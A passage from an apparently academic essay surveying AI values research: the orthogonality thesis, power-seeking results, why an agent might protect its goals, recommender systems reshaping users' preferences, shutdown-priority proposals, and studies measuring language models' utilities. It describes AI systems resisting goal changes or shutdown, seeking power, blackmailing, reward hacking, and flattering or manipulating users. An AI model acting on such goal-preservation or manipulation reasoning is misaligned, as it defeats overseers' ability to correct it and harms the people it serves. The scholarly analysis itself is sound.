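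Now suppose the machine can rewrite its utility function where Alice can see it, so that it wants to avoid breaking a promise more than it wants 10 paperclips. Alice helps, the machine pays her, and it ends up with 90 paperclips instead of 20. So even by its original goal, it does better to stop caring only about paperclips. The prisoner who needs to start caring about keeping agreements is in a similar position.

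Miller and colleagues expect machines to make such changes when three conditions hold. The change has to be an improvement according to the machine's old utility function, the machine has to care how others treat it, and those others have to be able to observe at least part of its utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change. A machine with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes. If many equally powerful machines competed to survive, they might all end up with nearly the same utility function.

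A more intelligent machine would notice more of these opportunities, so its goals would depend on its intelligence. But Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the *strong* version, nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, while in the *weak* version, each such combination is possible in some environment. Their cases count only against the strong version. Bostrom's phrase "in principle" suggests that he means the weak version, and he points out in the same paper that a machine might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments so that others will deal with it.

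These cases also don't suggest that intelligence makes goals better, because a machine would acquire whatever goals led others to cooperate or back down. Those goals might include keeping promises. But if a visible desire for revenge deterred attacks, they might also include taking revenge even when doing so greatly harmed the machine.

### Machines that reason about their ends

In response to the orthogonality thesis, Wright and Sparks would build machines that assess their own ends, rather than have engineers try to choose better goals. They think Russell is moving in the right direction, but his machine tries to work out what people want, and what people want is sometimes bad. Their machine would adopt ends because there was good reason to. They also say that a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. They don't claim that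 machines could be free in Kant's sense.

This proposal doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis. If machines can plan skilfully without reasoning well about ends, that is a reason to want machines that do both. But the proposal works as stated only if there are reasons for or against final ends, as realists believe. Humeans could accept a more modest version. For example, a machine might clarify a vague instruction by checking which interpretation best fits the person's other ends, as Marta did when she worked out what she meant by building something new.

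Engineers would struggle to tell whether a machine was responding to reasons. They could check its conclusions against their own moral judgments, but they would then be supplying the standard, and they could get it wrong as Midas did. If they trusted the machine when it disagreed with them, they couldn't easily tell a moral discovery from a malfunction.

Making machines responsive to reasons could also make them harder to control. Russell's machine has an incentive to consult people, and to let them switch it off, because it is uncertain about what they want and they know more about what they want than it does. Wright and Sparks think responsiveness to reasons would give a better explanation than Russell's of why a machine should be uncertain. But if a machine is uncertain about what is *good*, it should defer to people only as far as it thinks they are good judges of what is good. A machine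 that thought itself the better judge might see little reason to let anyone switch it off.

### Heylighen on knowledge and values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in practice. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the berry can poison it. The taste is both a judgment that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it will cause harm. He thinks that evolution built up many such mechanisms, which check one another, and that no single utility function governs them.

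Heylighen's main argument is that no agent could consider every possibility. If a chess player has about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, and the world is much more complicated than chess. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks it uses its values to judge what is relevant. A machine that judged every step only by how many paperclips would eventually result would never finish calculating.

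Pollock made a similar point about universal plans. It counts against machines that find the best action by exhaustive search, but it doesn't rule out machines with a single final goal. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining far fewer than 10⁸⁸ sequences. They estimate how promising a position is and look further along the better lines. These estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, since he counts any systematic preference as a value, but they are all instrumental to the goal of winning.

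Heylighen could answer that such shortcuts work only in a narrow domain, and a generally intelligent machine would need a much broader sense of what matters. But a machine whose goal is to count sand could learn that storms affect its count and poetry doesn't, without caring about storms for their own sake. So the argument shows that a machine needs many instrumental values, but it doesn't determine its final values.

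Heylighen's argument is stronger for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They learn by predicting human writing, so they absorb what people value along with what people know. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

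This is evidence about which goals are likely, though, while the thesis is about which are possible. It is also limited evidence of likelihood, because human writing includes the plans of villains, and a model that predicts it well has to predict those too. Heylighen also worries that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material with which to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants developers to train models to avoid such steps. Such training would hardly be necessary if learning from human texts reliably excluded them. He also describes *reward hacking*, in which an agent trained to maximise a score finds a way to raise it without doing what its designers intended. Training language models on scores may therefore weaken whatever good values they picked up from human writing.

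Heylighen adds that machines have no drive to survive or dominate, because they didn't evolve by competing for resources. This may be true, but survival could still be useful to a machine without such a drive, because its destruction would make most goals hard to achieve.

### What expected utility implies about power

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as surviving and acquiring resources, because these would help with so many goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests a version of this idea mathematically. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of at least three outcomes and expects to keep doing so with the same utilities.

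To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney gives it a randomly generated utility function. The method of generating it can't favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of utilities, and the agent is almost certain to care about the difference between at least two outcomes. He then says that one position gives an agent more power than another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries from there. There are several ways to define "wider":

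| The more powerful position offers | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some others | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in every direction | Is almost certain to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers once we swap some outcomes around, and some others | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
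| The same after swapping, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely than not to choose it |

For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can set the probability of each anywhere from 30% to 40%. In a strong position, it can set each anywhere from 20% to 60%. The strong position lets it make its preferred outcome more likely, whichever outcome that is. So unless it is indifferent between all three, it will choose the strong position, which matches the prediction in the second row.

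The philosopher Dmitri Gallow warns that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney admits that his first two results are fairly elementary, but they imply, he points out, that an agent certain to prefer the stronger position will also accept some small risk to reach it. The results also apply to survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent can, roughly speaking, get that same lottery by doing nothing.

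However, real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so the first two definitions rarely apply. The two that allow swapping can rank some of these choices, but not all of them. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every pair of positions could always match what random agents are more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. The expected utilities depend on how easily the agent is pleased:

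| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To predict which position a machine will choose, we need to know which kind of agent it is more likely to be, even if we don't know which outcomes it likes.

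Tarsney thinks his results are more informative about machines with a good chance at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the machine could already expect a very good result or trying to get the power would mean giving up too much. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, the results are much less predictive.

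These results also don't show that real machines will resemble random agents. Tarsney doesn't defend the orthogonality thesis, which wouldn't be enough because it concerns which goals are possible, not how often they occur. If Heylighen is right that language models absorb human values, their goals are far from random. A machine might also dislike seeking power for its own sake, and no result about random agents can show whether training gave it that dislike. It's also uncertain whether advanced machines will maximise expected utility, since Tarsney doubts the common argument that training would eliminate any that didn't.

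Even a machine that seeks power need not take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, so to predict it we need to know what both the machine and the people around it want.

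## AI agents and values that do not stay fixed

Suppose engineers have built a machine whose only final goal is to count sand, and they now want it to count shells instead. If the machine maximises expected utility, it evaluates this change using its current utility function, so the change will usually score as a loss.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

Say the machine predicts these results, in millions:

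| | Grains counted | Shells counted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old goal | 100 | 0 |
| Accept the new goal | 5 | 90 |

The machine's utility is the total number of grains counted by any machine, so keeping its goal scores 100 and accepting the new one scores 5. After the change, it would score keeping the old goal at 0 and accepting the new one at 90, so it would rank the change higher. But it has to decide before the change, using its original utility function.

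The argument works for almost any goal. Call the present function *u* and the proposed one *u′*:

1. The agent ranks its options by *u*.
2. If it keeps *u*, it will later follow the plan that scores highest by *u*.
3. If it switches to *u′*, it will later follow the plan that scores highest by *u′*.
4. By *u*, no available plan scores higher than the plan that is best by *u*.
5. So keeping *u* scores at least as high as switching:

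$$EU_u(\text{best plan by } u) \;\geq\; EU_u(\text{best plan by } u')$$

The two sides are equal only if *u* rates both plans equally. A machine that cared only about curing malaria would have the same reason to refuse to become a sand-counter. MacIntosh's point that people's values usually give them reason to keep those values rests on the same comparison. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) warns that a robot might resist its makers' attempts to change its objectives.

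The argument makes assumptions that may not hold for a real agent. For example, an agent could score each future by the function it would have in that future. It would then have reason to adopt whatever goal was easiest to satisfy, such as one that gave every outcome a million points.

The argument also assumes that *u* is complete and settled. London and Mohseni showed that an agent can expect to gain by making its values more precise, so it needn't resist that kind of change. A machine may also be uncertain what its goal is. Suppose it aims to count whatever the engineers had in mind, and after their request it puts the chance that they meant shells at 95%. Switching to shells now has an expected score of 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 5, or about 86, while continuing with sand has an expected score of 0.05 × 100, or 5, so the machine accepts the correction. But its underlying goal of counting what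 the engineers had in mind hasn't changed, and the argument implies that it would resist losing that goal.

An agent without foresight won't protect its goal either. A chess program that models only the board can't represent its own reprogramming, so it can't score that as a loss. An agent that does foresee the loss still has to weigh it against what it would lose by preventing it. The sand-counter would lose 95 by accepting the new goal, so it has no reason to resist if it would lose more by resisting.

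Finally, the fourth step assumes that the same plans are available whether or not the agent changes. This assumption can be false. Alice refused to help a machine that cared only about paperclips, so the machine achieved its old goal better once it had given that goal up. The engineers could likewise offer to build a second machine that would count 200 million grains if the sand-counter agreed to count shells, and the sand-counter would gain by agreeing.

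### Systems that change the people they serve

Engineers who want a machine to serve people's values can't avoid the problem by fixing the machine's goal, because those values also change, and the machine itself may change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. Normally the reward function is fixed. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, *θ*, for the state of mind of the person whom the system serves, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward depends on *θ*, and the system's actions can change *θ*. If the person judges each step by the state of mind she is in at the time, the total over *H* steps is

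$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the system's action, and *R* is the reward function that goes with the person's state of mind.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates such material at first and scores the first showing −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later showing +100. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step for *H* steps therefore scores 100 × (*H* − 2) in total. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing them is worse over one step, equal over two and better over any longer period.

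The system can end up manipulating Bob even if nobody designed it to, because his reactions are part of the environment and changing them is one way to raise the total. Carroll and colleagues consider cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. They prove that if the system can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the original one, influencing her becomes the best policy over a long enough period. The extra reward eventually outweighs any one-off loss. For example, a gain of 2 per step makes up for a loss of 100 after 50 steps.

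The verdict depends on whose evaluations count. Over ten steps, the scores are:

| Evaluations used | Show conspiracies every time | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end, applied to every step | 1,000 | 0 |

The middle row is a sum of scores from two different reward functions, which raises the same problem that Pettigrew and Bykvist faced with Marta's later selves. If we subtracted 150 from every score the converted Bob gives, his preferences would stay the same, but each later showing would count as −50 and the system would do better to leave him alone.

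Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble the objectives that favour influencing people. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use a person's reactions at each moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers, which is closer to using their evaluations at the end. A chatbot can then score well by flattering the person or hiding information from her.

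The mathematics alone may not identify the right standard for the system to use. Bob's original evaluations seem the obvious choice in his case, but the same numbers could describe Bill, if he hated his first night of Schubert and loved every night after it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can make the influence seem desirable, even though the mathematics stays the same.

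### Rules for influencing people

Using a person's original evaluations also has drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them.

A fixed standard also doesn't guarantee that the system will leave the person's values alone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that works from his present ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step −10. The sand-counter protects its function because its later actions depend on that function. Derek's assistant acts on a stored copy of his old ambition, so by the standard of that ambition it loses nothing when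 Derek himself stops sharing it.

Another idea is to make the system consider only the near future, so that it gains nothing from slow manipulation. This would protect Bob if the system looked only one step ahead. But it can encourage clickbait, because the system would count the immediate clicks and ignore the reader's later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and find a flaw in each. Their own most cautious proposal allows a policy *π* only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

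$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\text{do nothing}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Like Bykvist's Dominance, this compares scores only within a single row, so rescaling a row makes no difference. But it gives every possible self a veto. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracies, and a Bill who hated his first night of Schubert would veto the music. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only policy left. They think designers must either accept that or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

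These examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the system can predict exactly how the person's evaluations would change. A real system would have to learn to make these predictions, which makes the problem harder. Even perfect predictions of Bob's reactions wouldn't determine whether the system should convert him.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that designers try to control how people's preferences change. They describe several layers of preferences, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. These layers change with age and circumstances, and people form them partly by acting. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. So a system may affect what someone wants merely by asking her to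 choose.

They therefore want systems to keep the development of a person's values within certain limits. That development should be coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, have the person's endorsement on reflection, be safe from manipulation, and leave her more able to act under uncertainty. The requirement of accurate beliefs would probably protect Bob. It wouldn't settle the case of the pill that makes Idris indifferent to his parents and fascinated by tidal barrages, because the pill needn't give him any false beliefs. Idris would reject the change beforehand and might endorse it afterwards, so a requirement of reflective endorsement has to specify when the reflection takes place.

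Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to representing values as bare rankings. A ranking treats an addict's choice to keep scrolling just like a considered choice to see friends. It also omits people's reasons, for instance that someone values honesty because it enables trust. They propose *thick models of value*, which would record these reasons and help a system tell a change of values that a person would endorse from one caused by pressure or manipulation. An assistant using such a model might work out that someone asking for help with her health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

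Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical. It would give a machine more information than a utility table does, and a Humean could welcome a record of how Idris's concerns fit together. But they also want the models to separate legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from fads and addictions, partly by relying on what most people recognise as a value. Realists will ask whether most people are right, and Humeans will ask why the majority's view should govern someone who cares most about a fad.

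Benavoli and colleagues focus on uncertain and incomplete preferences. In their model, a robot learns a person's utility function from her choices and can either act or leave the decision to her. If she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

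Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a choice can make a sensible person look irrational. Someone who can't rank saving a life against a sum of money might pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumed she could rank everything would treat the reversal as a mistake and might rely less on her choices. Benavoli and colleagues would let people leave options unranked.

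They also propose that an instruction to shut down should outrank every other consideration. No amount of success at a task, and no gamble on it, could then make up for disobeying, so the proposal gives up von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. These measures help with a machine that might otherwise resist correction. They do less for Bob, because a robot can be suitably uncertain about his current preferences and still shape his later ones.

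*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that aligning machines with human values is better defined as an ongoing process than as a single achievement. This definition fits all of these proposals, but a process also needs a standard for telling when it is going well.

### Behaviour that fits any values

All these systems have to find out what people value, usually by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal this. They describe a person as having a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

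$$\pi = p(R)$$

Two explanations of Idris's decision to stay fit equally well:

- He wants to be near his parents, and he chooses what best serves his wants.
- He wants to be far from his parents, and he chooses what worst serves his wants.

Watching a person in other situations won't show us what they want, because reversing both their wants and their planning would produce the same behaviour in every one. Any reward function fits any behaviour, since some possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour.

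Choosing the simplest explanation would not tell us what Idris wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both parts adds only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are simpler still. One is that Idris wants to do exactly what he does at every moment and never makes a mistake. Another is that he wants nothing and acts as he does anyway.

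An explanation that his friends would accept has to include his actual biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would need many such details, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

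They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. They compare this with Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

The blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* applies the result to changing values. In its example, an agent presses one button until someone else presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch might have forced the agent to act against its values, freed it to act on them, or given it new ones. Its behaviour is the same in all three cases. Similarly, an observer who knew only what Bob did before and after his conversion couldn't tell whether he had changed his values or lost the ability to act on them.

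Looking inside an agent may not settle what its goal is. A commenter on the post suggests that reward functions properly apply only to agents that choose actions by predicting their results, such as chess programs. But even a chess program's goal can be unclear. Replying to a different commenter, the post's author mentions a program that tries hard to keep its bishops. Keeping them might be one of its goals, or it might be trying to win and overvaluing them because of a programming error. Reading its code would show how highly it rates a bishop, but not which description is right.

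Humeans who treat values as psychological states can accept the result. Fehige's view that wanting something involves pleasure at the thought of it is a normative assumption, and people rely on similar ones when they judge each other. It is less clear which assumptions to use for a machine.

### Whether language models have consistent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two it preferred. The model had to answer A or B. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

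They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. It gives each outcome an average utility and a variance, so the model doesn't have to answer the same way every time. Let *d* be the average for outcome *x* minus the average for outcome *y*, and let *s*² be the sum of their variances. Then

$$\text{probability of choosing } x \text{ over } y = \Phi(d/s)$$

The standard normal distribution function Φ turns the ratio *d*/*s* into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model should pick each outcome half the time. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model should pick the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

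The utility function fitted larger models' preferences better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random within each pair. Larger models also rated gambles closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

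Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

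Khan and colleagues also asked five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for example by listing the answers in reverse order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' letters written to express contrasting cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. When they told models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as people's answers differed between countries. An optimised prompt reduced this to about twice as much.

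Khan and colleagues don't claim to have refuted all attempts to measure models' values. They averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from fitted curves. Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and found that the rankings of outcomes stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and deliberate typos. Both sets of results could be correct, since a ranking averaged over many questions can remain stable while individual answers change.

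### Indifference, or something else

The studies disagree more directly about what counts as a preference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered A whichever option was listed first. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o said A in both orders. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. The researchers concluded that always answering A was how it expressed indifference, and the utility function fit better when they counted such answers as ties.

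That reading of the car example is plausible, but it is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it classifies some answers as preferences and others as a habit. GPT-4o's answers about human lives also have two possible explanations. It may value lives equally and answer arbitrarily when forced to choose, or it may value them unequally and have learned to deny it.

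The test that separates indifference from an inability to compare would help here. If the model is indifferent between ten lives in one country and ten in another, it should prefer eleven in one to ten in the other. If it still answers "No preference", it either cannot rank the options or is declining to answer.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, its predictions matched the model's answers almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those answers. So the model contains information about how it ranks outcomes, but this doesn't establish that it uses that information to choose.

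Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models favour keeping their values. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with others. Larger models tended to rate a reversal worse when it affected a stronger preference, as the goal-preservation argument predicts. But a model might rate such a future badly because the new preference would sound harmful in any AI system. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values. They also retrained a small model to match the preferences of simulated citizens.

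A stable ranking today also needn't produce stable plans. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to five years. Its answers fitted *hyperbolic* discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 plus the number of months it must wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, because it values the later payment at only $750. If both payments come a year later, it prefers the $1,500, because it values that at about $107 and the $1,000 at about $77. If it applies the same rule again after the year has passed, it will reverse its choice, like the people Strotz studied.

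A utility function therefore summarizes well how the larger models answer when they must choose between two written outcomes and researchers average over many questions. It predicts their answers much less well when the format changes. Both studies appeared in early 2025, so they don't cover later models. If coherence kept rising with size, newer models may fit a utility function better, but that wouldn't by itself show that a model cares about anything for its own sake.

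Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rate some situations by their likely results, as an agent with instrumental values would. But a model could produce the same ratings by predicting what a person would say, in which case the final values would be the person's.
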